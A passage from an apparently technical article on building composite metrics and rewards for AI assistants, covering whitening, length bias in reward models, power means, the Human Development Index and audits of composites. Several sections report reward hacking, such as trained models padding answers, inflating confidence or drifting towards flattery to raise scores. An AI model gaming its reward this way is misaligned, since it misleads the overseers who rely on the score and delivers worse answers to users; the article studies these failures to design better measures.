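In the last row, the faster hardware happens to cancel out the extra writing time, so length and speed are uncorrelated across the ten candidates. But any one assistant still takes longer to write a longer answer. A designer who checked only the correlation wouldn't expect a reward for length to make assistants slower.

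Two measures can be closely related in the data even if their correlation is zero. If the best answers have 200 words and quality falls equally for shorter and longer answers, length and quality can be uncorrelated although length predicts quality well.

### Screening, principal components and whitening

The standard statistical tools all work on correlations in the data. In the earlier effective-weight example, the three dimensions each have a variance of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate at 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent of both.

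The simplest tool is correlation screening, in which the designer calculates the correlation between every two dimensions and drops or merges one of any pair above a threshold, such as 0.8. Here the designer would drop $x_2$, leaving $x_1$ and $x_3$ with half the weight each. Screening would also drop technical accuracy because it correlates with billing accuracy, and it can miss redundancy that involves more than two dimensions. Suppose the company adds an overall grade that is the average of accuracy and speed, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The grade adds no information, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.71, below the threshold.

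Principal component analysis, which researchers use to measure overlap between benchmarks, can also replace the dimensions with new, uncorrelated ones. In the example these are

$$c_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = x_3, \qquad c_3 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with variances of 1.9, 1 and 0.1. A designer who keeps $c_1$ and $c_2$, rescales them to the same variance and weights them equally will count the shared property once. But it may be tempting to use $c_1$ alone as the composite, since it captures the most variation (63%), and that would give $x_3$ a weight of zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two marks for length and $x_3$ was accuracy, the company would then rank its assistants purely on length. The component $c_3$ is hard to interpret, because it rewards one mark for length and penalises the other.

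Whitening keeps the number of dimensions but removes every correlation between them. The designer multiplies the scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists the variances and covariances. This gives

$$z_1 = 1.94x_1 - 1.22x_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.94x_2 - 1.22x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_3$$

Each $z$ has variance 1, and no two are correlated. Their sum is the composite $0.73x_1 + 0.73x_2 + x_3$. Its coefficients are the *whitened uniform* weights, which account for correlation and did better than equal weights in the rubric tests.

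### The weights that minimise an error bound

Shen and colleagues justify their weights with a bound on how often a judge prefers the worse of two answers. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the first answer is truly better and $-1$ if the second is. Each criterion $k$ gives a verdict that averages $\mu_k Y$. The number $\mu_k$ is the criterion's edge, which is 0 if the criterion is no better than a coin toss. Whatever remains of the verdict is noise, and $\Sigma$ now stands for the covariance matrix of that noise. If every edge is positive and the noise has no heavy tails, then

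$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w \cdot \mu)^2}{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\right)$$

The numerator grows with how strongly the weighted verdicts favour the better answer on average. The denominator is the variance of their combined noise, which overlapping criteria increase because their errors add up instead of cancelling out. (If the noise depends on which answer is better, the bound uses the worse case.)

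The bound is loose. A single criterion that picks the better answer 75% of the time has an edge of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.75, so the bound on its error rate is 85%, while the true rate is 25%. But if the combined noise follows a normal distribution, the weights that minimise the bound also minimise the error rate, so minimising the bound seems reasonable.

Minimising the bound means maximising the fraction. Write $v = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $a = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mu$. Then $w \cdot \mu = v \cdot a$ and $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w = v \cdot v$, so

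$$\frac{(w \cdot \mu)^2}{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w} = \frac{(v \cdot a)^2}{v \cdot v} \leq a \cdot a$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $v$ points in the same direction as $a$, that is, when $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu$. The optimal weights are therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

To use this formula, a designer has to know the edges, and measuring them takes examples with known right answers. To avoid needing labels, Shen and colleagues use $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. They prove that this gives the best guarantee if the entries of $a$ are non-negative and the designer has no reason to expect any of them to be larger than the others. The guarantee is weak for a long rubric, however, because with $m$ criteria the fraction could be as low as $1/m$ of its maximum, which is 5% for 20 criteria.

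### Why whitening corrects double-counting only in part

Suppose that the three dimensions have equal edges and the noise correlations given above. The table compares the weightings, each scaled so that $x_3$ has a weight of 1.

| Weights | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Pair's share of the variance | Fraction, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 each | 1 | 79% | 91% |
| Whitened uniform, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$ | 0.73 each | 1 | 67% | 98% |
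| Optimal, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ | 0.53 each | 1 | 51% | 100% |

The whitened composite is the sum of three uncorrelated scores, each with a variance of 1. Two of them come from the pair, so the pair's share is two thirds, whether its correlation is 0.5 or 0.999. Whitening thus removes the weight that the pair gained through correlation, which had raised its share from 67% to 79%, but leaves the weight it gained by being listed as two items. The optimal weights correct for both. At a correlation of $\rho$, they give the pair a share of $2/(3+\rho)$, which falls from 67% for unrelated dimensions to 50% for identical ones.

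Whitening is suboptimal here because it treats $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ as equally informative. But $z_1$ and $z_2$ largely measure the difference between two near-duplicates, and if both have the same edge, that difference provides little information about which answer is better. Uniform weights after whitening would be optimal only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each had an edge 38% larger than $x_3$'s.

Judging by the last column, the choice of weights hardly matters for comparing two finished answers, since even uniform weights reach 91% of the maximum. It matters more in training, where a trick that raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by one point adds 2 points to the score under uniform weights, 1.45 under whitened uniform weights and 1.05 under the optimal ones, while a one-point gain in $x_3$ always adds 1.

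### Estimating the correlations without labels

The matrix $\Sigma$ in the bound describes noise, meaning what remains of the verdicts once the true answer is known. Without labels, nobody can separate noise from quality, so Shen and colleagues estimate the covariance of the criteria's raw scores. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, the raw verdicts have covariance $\Sigma + \mu\mu^{\mathsf T}$. The term $\mu\mu^{\mathsf T}$ appears because useful criteria all tend to favour the better answer.

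Whitening with the raw second moment $\Sigma + \mu\mu^{\mathsf T}$ instead of the covariance $\Sigma$ only rescales the optimal weights, because $(\Sigma + \mu\mu^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\mu$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but it can distort whitened uniform weights. Suppose three criteria have independent noise with a variance of 1, and the first two have an edge of 1 while the third has none. Whitening the noise would leave the three weights equal, but whitening the raw verdicts gives weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 1, so the useless criterion counts the most. Shen and colleagues' filter for misaligned criteria should catch those that point the wrong way, but a useless one could pass.

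The estimate also needs a lot of data. A rubric of 20 criteria has 210 variances and covariances, and the designer can't invert the estimated matrix with fewer than 20 scored answers. The eight sample answers used to write a rubric would not be enough. Errors do the most harm when dimensions are highly correlated, which is also when the designer most needs the correction. If two dimensions correlate at 0.9, a small error in the covariances can change $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ by about 16 times the size of the error, and at 0.99 by 500 times.

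### Negative weights and properties that belong together

Suppose $x_1$ has an edge of 1 and its near-duplicate $x_2$ has an edge of 0.8. The optimal weights are then 1.47 for $x_1$ and −0.53 for $x_2$. Because $x_2$ shares most of its noise with $x_1$, subtracting some of it cancels more noise than information. The negative weight makes sense for judging two finished answers, but in training it would reward the model for doing worse on $x_2$, even if customers want $x_2$.

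Whitened uniform weights can also be negative. For example, a dimension gets a negative weight if it correlates at 0.7 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other. Shen and colleagues define a rubric reward as having only non-negative weights, so a designer would have to add that constraint when calculating the weights, and the simple formulas would no longer apply.

Important properties may also correlate for good reasons. *Not All Criteria Matter* objects that whitening ignores how important each criterion is. In one of its examples, equal weights favour an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose a rubric for that question rewards naming the right city, correctly explaining how it became the capital, and including a heading. If the two factual criteria correlate at 0.9 and the heading is independent of both, weights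 of $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ raise the heading's share of the nominal weight from 33% to 49%. Replacing the ones with the true edges would give the heading very little weight. The problem is therefore the assumption of equal edges, which is hard to avoid without labels or some other judgement of importance.

### Separating length from quality in reward models

A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. People often prefer the longer one, so the model learns to reward length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to build orthogonality into the reward model. Their model gives each answer one score for quality and one for length, and the sum of the two has to predict people's preferences. During training, one penalty pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. A second penalty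 pushes the two sets of weights that produce the scores to be perpendicular. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. The quality and length scores have covariance $W_Q C W_L^{\mathsf T}$, where $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are their weights and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the reward model's internal features. This can be far from zero even when $W_Q W_L^{\mathsf T}$ is zero, so the perpendicularity penalty wouldn't be enough by itself.

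The quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted preferences with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But its accuracy on two kinds of answer pairs shows that some of the length bias remained.

| Pairs in which people preferred | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

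When people preferred the shorter answer, the longer one still got the higher quality score more than half the time, even though the score had almost no correlation with length. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to the correlation across a batch of answers to many questions, while people compared two answers to the same question.

The method still helped in training. Chen and colleagues compared language models trained on ODIN's quality score with models trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty, at three matched average answer lengths. Eight students preferred the ODIN models' answers at every length, though each comparison used only 60 questions.

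Later corrections have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adjusts rewards with a probe that detects length. On answers unlike those used to fit the probe, the correction raised one reward model's rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 and made no significant difference to two others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets several formatting features at once, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. This covers more biases, but optimisation pressure may still shift to an untargeted bias.

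Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of shift in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model and a penalty for each token (roughly, each word) it wrote, and ran each setting four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
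| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. Length and confidence are defined separately, but here penalising length raised confidence. The rise was small, though, and the loss of accuracy may have another cause, such as the model having less room to work out its answers. The penalty was also a fixed amount per token, which is cruder than ODIN's separate scores.

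It is unclear whether a designer could have predicted the shift from correlations measured beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery. But in the training experiment, a different measure of flattery did not change significantly.

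They also prove a more general result. They construct four cases in which the true quality, all the measured features, and the rewards before and after a correction have the same joint distribution on the test answers across all four cases. The cases differ only in the language model the developer starts from, yet the outcomes after training range from a clean success to a drop in true quality. Zero correlation on a fixed set of answers is therefore not enough to show that a developer can change length without changing something else.

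Existing corrections can reduce the overall correlation between reward and length and still leave a bias among answers to the same question. When Lamparth and colleagues retested a published calibration method on five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias instead of shifting it.

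### Distortion as an angle

Orthogonality describes how dimensions relate to each other. Incentives depend on how the composite relates to the target. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two quantities, its distortion and its risk. Risk is the noise in the measure. Distortion is the angle $\theta$ between two vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{f \cdot g}{|f|\,|g|}$$

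The entries of $g$ are how much the measure rewards a unit of each kind of effort, and the entries of $f$ are how much that unit is worth to the designer. When the angle between $g$ and $f$ is 0, the measure rewards each kind of effort in proportion to its value. At 90 degrees, it gives no useful incentive, so a designer doesn't want orthogonality here.

A simple model shows how much value is lost when there is an angle $\theta$ between $f$ and $g$. Suppose an effort of $e$ costs the developer $\tfrac{1}{2}|e|^2$, and the company pays $b$ for each point of the measure. The developer then chooses $e = bg$, and the value to the company minus the cost of the effort is $b\,f \cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2$. At the best choice of $b$, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2\cos^2\theta$. A perfect measure would give $\tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2$, so the company gets a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the maximum.

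The angle measures both of the help-desk formula's flaws on the same scale. Suppose customers value a point of accuracy as much as a point of speed, even for assistants already at the cap, and don't value length at all.

| Formula | Reward for accuracy, length and speed | Angle | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single $L$, no cap | 1 : 1 : 1 | 35° | 67% |
| $T$ and $D$ separate, no cap | 1 : 2 : 1 | 55° | 33% |
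| Single $L$, speed at the cap | 1 : 1 : 0 | 60° | 25% |
| $T$ and $D$ separate, speed at the cap | 1 : 2 : 0 | 72° | 10% |

The real distortion is probably worse, because the model ignores how easy it is to add length.

Across finished systems, a composite can correlate strongly with what customers value even when the angle between the two is wide. If accuracy and length correlate at 0.9 across the candidates, speed is independent of both, and all three are equally spread, the composite in the second row correlates at 0.87 with what customers value, although the cosine of the angle is only 0.58. The correlation would break if a developer padded the answers, making them longer but no more accurate.

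Orthogonal dimensions don't guarantee a small angle either. Suppose customers value accuracy, speed and privacy equally, but the composite contains only accuracy and speed. Even if those two are independent in all three senses, the angle is 35 degrees. Redundant dimensions don't always cause distortion. If customers value only accuracy and speed, and value them equally, a composite that lists accuracy twice with a weight of one quarter each and speed once with a weight of one half has an angle of 0. Calculating the angle requires first deciding what a point of each property is worth, including the properties that the composite leaves out.

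## Ways of combining dimensions and how to test the result

Even a designer who knows what each property is worth has to decide whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. For example, suppose two help-desk assistants both answer within two seconds, but X scores 80 for accuracy and 80 for length, while Y scores 65 and 100. The table gives their composites under five formulas. The last four use a single $L$ in place of thoroughness and detail.

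| Formula | X | Y | Extra length that offsets one lost point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with length counted twice | 85.0 | 91.25 | 0.5 points |
| Arithmetic mean | 86.7 | 88.3 | 1 point |
| Geometric mean | 86.2 | 86.6 | 1 point for X, 1.5 for Y |
| Minimum | 80 | 65 | No amount |
| Arithmetic mean, with a gate at 75 for accuracy | 86.7 | 0 | 1 point, but no amount below 75 |

Merging the duplicates cuts Y's lead from 6.25 points to 1.7, and the geometric mean cuts it to 0.4. Of these five formulas, only the minimum and the gate rank X first.

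So removing redundancy doesn't settle how much accuracy should matter. Somebody still has to decide whether X's 15 extra correct answers per hundred are worth more than Y's 20 extra points for length. The company could also put X first by keeping the arithmetic mean and changing the weights. If length and speed share the remaining weight equally, X leads whenever accuracy has more than 40% of the weight.

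The three means in the table belong to one family, the power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. As $p$ decreases, a high score on one dimension compensates less for a low score on another. X overtakes Y when $p$ falls below about -0.33, so the harmonic mean ($p = -1$) also puts X first, by 85.7 to 84.8. Choosing $p$, like choosing the weights, is a judgement about what matters.

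### The exploit that each rule invites

Under an arithmetic mean, a developer does best to improve whatever is cheapest to improve, which for the help desk is length.

The geometric mean makes proportional changes count equally, so the easiest way to raise the composite is often to improve a very low score slightly. Suppose an assistant takes 40 seconds to answer and scores 5 for speed. Cutting the time to 33 seconds raises the speed score to 6, a gain of 20%. Its accuracy could then fall from 80 to 67 without lowering the composite, even though customers would hardly notice the faster reply. The geometric mean doesn't correct double-counting either. It gives X 84.6 and Y 89.8 on the original four scores.

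Multiplication also causes trouble when one score is zero, because the total is then zero however high the other scores are. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require that any penalty factor a driving planner can't avoid early in training, such as the one for discomfort, stay above zero. Otherwise the planner would get no reward and have nothing to learn from. If penalties keep multiplying as a task goes on, a system can also score higher by stopping early, as happened in the CARLA competition.

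Exact duplicates don't affect the minimum, since listing length twice doesn't change the lowest score. But the minimum depends only on the weakest dimension. X could slow down from 2 seconds to 2.5, which lowers its speed score from 100 to 80, and keep the same composite. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If an assistant's true score is 80 on every dimension and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, the expected minimum is 75.8 with three dimensions and 72.3 with ten.

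Only below its threshold does a gate stop gains on one dimension from offsetting losses on another. Above it, X could still lose 5 points of accuracy, gain 6 of length, and come out slightly ahead. The threshold also rewards repeated attempts. On a test of 100 questions, an assistant whose true accuracy is 72% has a nearly 30% chance of reaching a threshold of 75. If a developer submits five versions of similar quality, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one will pass is about 80%.

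With constraints, the designer maximises one dimension and sets limits on the others. The company could look for the most accurate assistant that answers within four seconds and keeps $L$ below 85. This would exclude Y and remove any reward for padding. But developers would have no reason to beat the four-second limit, and a developer who can gain accuracy by using more time will use all four seconds.

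### The Human Development Index

The United Nations switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in the 2010 edition of its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas:

$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(I_{\text{life}} + I_{\text{school}} + I_{\text{income}}\right), \qquad H_{\text{new}} = \left(I_{\text{life}} \times I_{\text{school}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

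Each $I$ is a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and income enters as a logarithm. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, says the change was meant to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes.

Ravallion, an economist, asked how much extra income would keep a country's index constant if its people lived one year less. Let $y$ be income per person and $\ell$ life expectancy, with the index's bounds as subscripts. For small changes, the extra income as a share of $y$ is

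$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{\ln(y_{\max}/y_{\min})}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \text{geometric: } \frac{\ln(y/y_{\min})}{\ell - \ell_{\min}}$$

Under the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life is worth the same share of income in every country, about 10% with the bounds of 2010. Under the geometric mean, the share varies by country and shrinks towards zero as income approaches the lower bound. Zimbabwe's income was just above that bound, so a year of life there was worth $0.51, less than 0.3% of income. A policy that shortened each Zimbabwean's life by a year but raised their annual income by 52 cents would have counted as progress in human development. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe, although incomes were only 460 times as high. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight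 of 169 countries.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs are irrelevant to it and that calculating them is incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez also criticised the old index for having constant trade-offs, which makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion seems right, because any formula that turns several scores into one implies exchange rates between them, whether or not its designers calculate them.

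A better defence of the geometric mean is that a rule limiting compensation between dimensions should give the most credit for improving the weakest one, and income was by far Zimbabwe's weakest. But which dimension counts as weakest depends on the bounds, and Ravallion notes that other bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the switch to the geometric mean. An AI developer who takes a geometric mean of rescaled benchmark scores faces the same problem, because setting a benchmark's zero point just below the weakest model's result makes that benchmark dominate the model's overall score.

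In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion also objected that the new index valued schooling at many times its economic return, and he proposed an alternative family of indices. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the two and finds that the alternatives have more sensible trade-offs, but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. A designer should therefore check both trade-offs and rankings, because a plausible ranking of existing systems doesn't guarantee plausible incentives for improving them.

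### A penalty for unbalanced scores

The Mazziotta–Pareto index, which statisticians have used to measure well-being and development, keeps the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty for imbalance. If a system's scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its composite is

$$\mathrm{MPI} = m - \frac{s^2}{m}$$

With the penalty, two systems with the same average get different final scores if one has more uneven scores across dimensions. Applied directly to the merged help-desk scores, the penalty subtracts 1.0 points from X and 3.1 from Y, so X leads 85.6 to 85.3.

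That result depends on the scale. One version of the index rescales each dimension to run from 70 to 130 instead of 0 to 100. The same assistants then score 121.7 and 122.2, and Y ranks first again, because adding 70 to every dimension score makes the gaps between those scores small relative to their mean.

The penalty can also make the composite rise when a score falls. An assistant with scores of 100, 20 and 20 has a composite of 16.2 on the 0 to 100 scale. If its developer lowers the best score to 90, the composite rises to 18.2, because the penalty falls by more than the mean does. This is less likely when scores cluster around 100, but the penalty is also weaker then.

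*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine scores from several reward models that score the same property: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third is similar to the Mazziotta–Pareto index, but a large variance here means that the reward models disagree and the score may be unreliable, whereas in the index it means that the system is better at some things than at others.

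### Softer limits in language-model training

Researchers who train language models on learned rewards have tried softer limits than a hard cap, and some of these limits also determine how much one reward can compensate for another.

#### Taking the logarithm before adding

In the standard model behind learned rewards, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that people prefer the first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and replace the reward $r$ with

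$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the reference answer, and $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the answer is good. The slope of $u$ is one minus that probability, so a small increase in $r$ raises $u$ by half as much when the probability is 50% and by only a hundredth as much when it is 99%. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a standard penalty for departing from the original model, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

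Adding the transformed rewards also limits how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another, much as a geometric mean does. Suppose answer 1 is good with probability 0.9 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while answer 2 has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards, measured relative to the reference answers, have the same sum (4.39 in log odds). Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which puts answer 1 ahead, with 0.81 against 0.45.

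This product equals the probability that an answer is good in every respect only if the judgements are independent for a given answer, so overlapping dimensions still count twice. If two rewards both measured length and each gave a probability of 0.9, the true joint probability would be 0.9, but the formula would give 0.81.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. Training with the transformed rewards improved more answers in both respects than training with the best weighted sum of raw rewards, at every strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained on a single transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

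The reference is a new setting that has to be chosen carefully. A low reference for one property makes its reward flatten early and shifts training to the others, so the references in effect weight the properties. In a separate test, applying the log-sigmoid without a suitable reference for each question gave worse results than using the raw reward.

#### Holding each reward at a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the level at which each reward stops tracking quality. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations using two rewards, one for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and one for having the same intent. As a stand-in for quality, they averaged other measures of wording and diversity. When they maximised either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell.

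Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the turning points found for each reward separately, and the joint values worked better as targets. A designer who sets each dimension's cap in isolation may therefore set the wrong caps if the dimensions are correlated.

The paper's most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding each reward at its target. During training, a reward's weight rises when the reward is below target and can turn negative when it is above. In the help-desk example, a model would earn points for length if its answers were short and lose points if they were very long. Both this method and a variant that treats the targets as minimums did better than a fixed weighted sum. Moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse.

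These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used one small model and two simple rewards. Finding the targets also requires repeated access to a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, but still locates the turning point by comparing that reward with a second, "gold" model.

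#### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off towards an upper limit. They use $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm and average it over several reference answers. They compared this with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the model before this training, which scores 50%. They chose the best checkpoint on a different test, so its win rate isn't always the higher of the two figures.

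| Reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| ODIN's quality score | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Bounding the reward mostly kept the model from getting worse after its peak, which gives developers more time to stop training. It didn't produce a better model at the peak. Clipping failed, presumably because its limits are tied to the running mean and so rise with the rewards. ODIN, which is meant to separate quality from length, ended with answers about four times as long as before training.

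The results cover one reward at a time, so they don't show which function is best for a composite. A high score on one dimension compensates for a low score on another more in a sum of sigmoids than in a sum of log-sigmoids. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 of being good on two dimensions scores higher than one with 0.5 and 0.5 if the developer adds the probabilities (1.01 against 1.00), but much lower if the developer adds their logarithms. The need for bounds depends on the training method. With GRPO, which compares answers within a group, Fu, Zhao and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with the raw reward, and the sigmoid helped only slightly.

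Fan and colleagues ran a more recent test in 2026, using GRPO for training and rubrics with many criteria per answer. Mistral 7B scored 48.5 on WritingBench when trained on the sum of sigmoid scores, higher than with raw scores but lower than with scores clipped to limits that adapt to each group of answers. The sigmoid's fixed midpoint is one weakness, because when most of a judge's scores for a group are negative, the sigmoid squeezes them together near zero, including those of the best answers.

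The adaptive limits didn't always beat the raw scores. On one test set, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and equal weights, they ordered 81.0% of groups correctly, against 81.6% for the raw scores. Weighting the criteria by their official importance didn't reliably help either, since it lowered the share of correctly ordered groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. However, this measure counts how many criteria an answer meets, so it doesn't capture any benefit from favouring the important ones.

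### An audit for a finished composite

A designer can test a composite without knowing in advance which flaw it has. Suppose the company has scored five assistants with its original formula.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Length | Speed | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 65 | 100 | 100 | 91.25 |
| X | 80 | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| R | 85 | 60 | 100 | 76.25 |
| P | 95 | 50 | 100 | 73.75 |
| Q | 75 | 60 | 50 | 61.25 |

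The quickest check is to correlate every pair of dimensions. Thoroughness and detail correlate at 1, so one duplicates the other. Accuracy and length correlate at −0.84, but with only five assistants the 95% interval runs from about −0.99 to 0.17, so the company shouldn't conclude much from it. Correlations don't explain why two dimensions move together, and dimensions that correlate now can stop doing so after training.

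The effective weights are 70% for length (thoroughness and detail combined), 39% for speed and −9% for accuracy. The negative weight is a serious warning because more accurate assistants tend to rank lower. But effective weights depend on which systems are in the sample, and they don't measure how many points a developer would gain by changing one system.

The figure for speed is misleading, and the company could see this by counting the assistants at each dimension's ceiling. Four of the five have the maximum speed score, so speed only separates Q from the rest. Without Q, speed's effective weight would be zero. This count shows saturation at the stated maximum but not at hidden ceilings, such as the one that faulty tests create in SWE-bench Verified. It also doesn't show whether customers would benefit from faster replies.

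The company can then remove one dimension at a time, rescale the remaining weights and rank the assistants again. Removing accuracy leaves the order the same, so the composite hardly reflects the property that customers probably care about most. Removing either thoroughness or detail only puts R and P in a tie for third place, but removing both reverses the order of the top four to P, R, X, Y. Removing single dimensions misses the effect of duplicates because the remaining one still measures much the same thing, so the company should also remove correlated dimensions as a group. Even then, the test only covers the ranking of these five assistants, not how a developer could tune a sixth to raise its score.

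To check whether the composite can be exploited, someone has to try to raise the score without raising quality. The company could instruct X to restate each answer in different words. If $L$ rises from 80 to 100 and replies still take less than two seconds, the composite goes from 85 to 95, and X overtakes Y without answering any more questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues' test with wrong-way driving plans worked in the same way. Such a test gives direct evidence of an exploit, but a person will only try the tricks that come to mind. To look for others, the company can train a model to maximise the score with no other restraint, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with each of their rewards, and then read the highest-scoring answers. If no exploit is found, the attempt may just have been too weak.

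The last test compares the composite with a measure that was not used to build it or in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The company could show customers pairs of answers from successive versions of an assistant and ask which solved their problem. If the composite keeps rising but customers stop preferring the newer version, something is wrong, even if the cause is unknown. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the preference rate is about 5 percentage points, so the test will miss small declines.

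*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, which are expensive. This makes frequent checks affordable, but a held-out judge, whether a model or a person, misses any flaw it shares with the composite. If customers also mistake long answers for good ones, the company needs to check whether their problems came back the following week. A measure is no longer held out once the designer has used it to choose weights, caps or targets, so the final check needs data that nobody has used for tuning.
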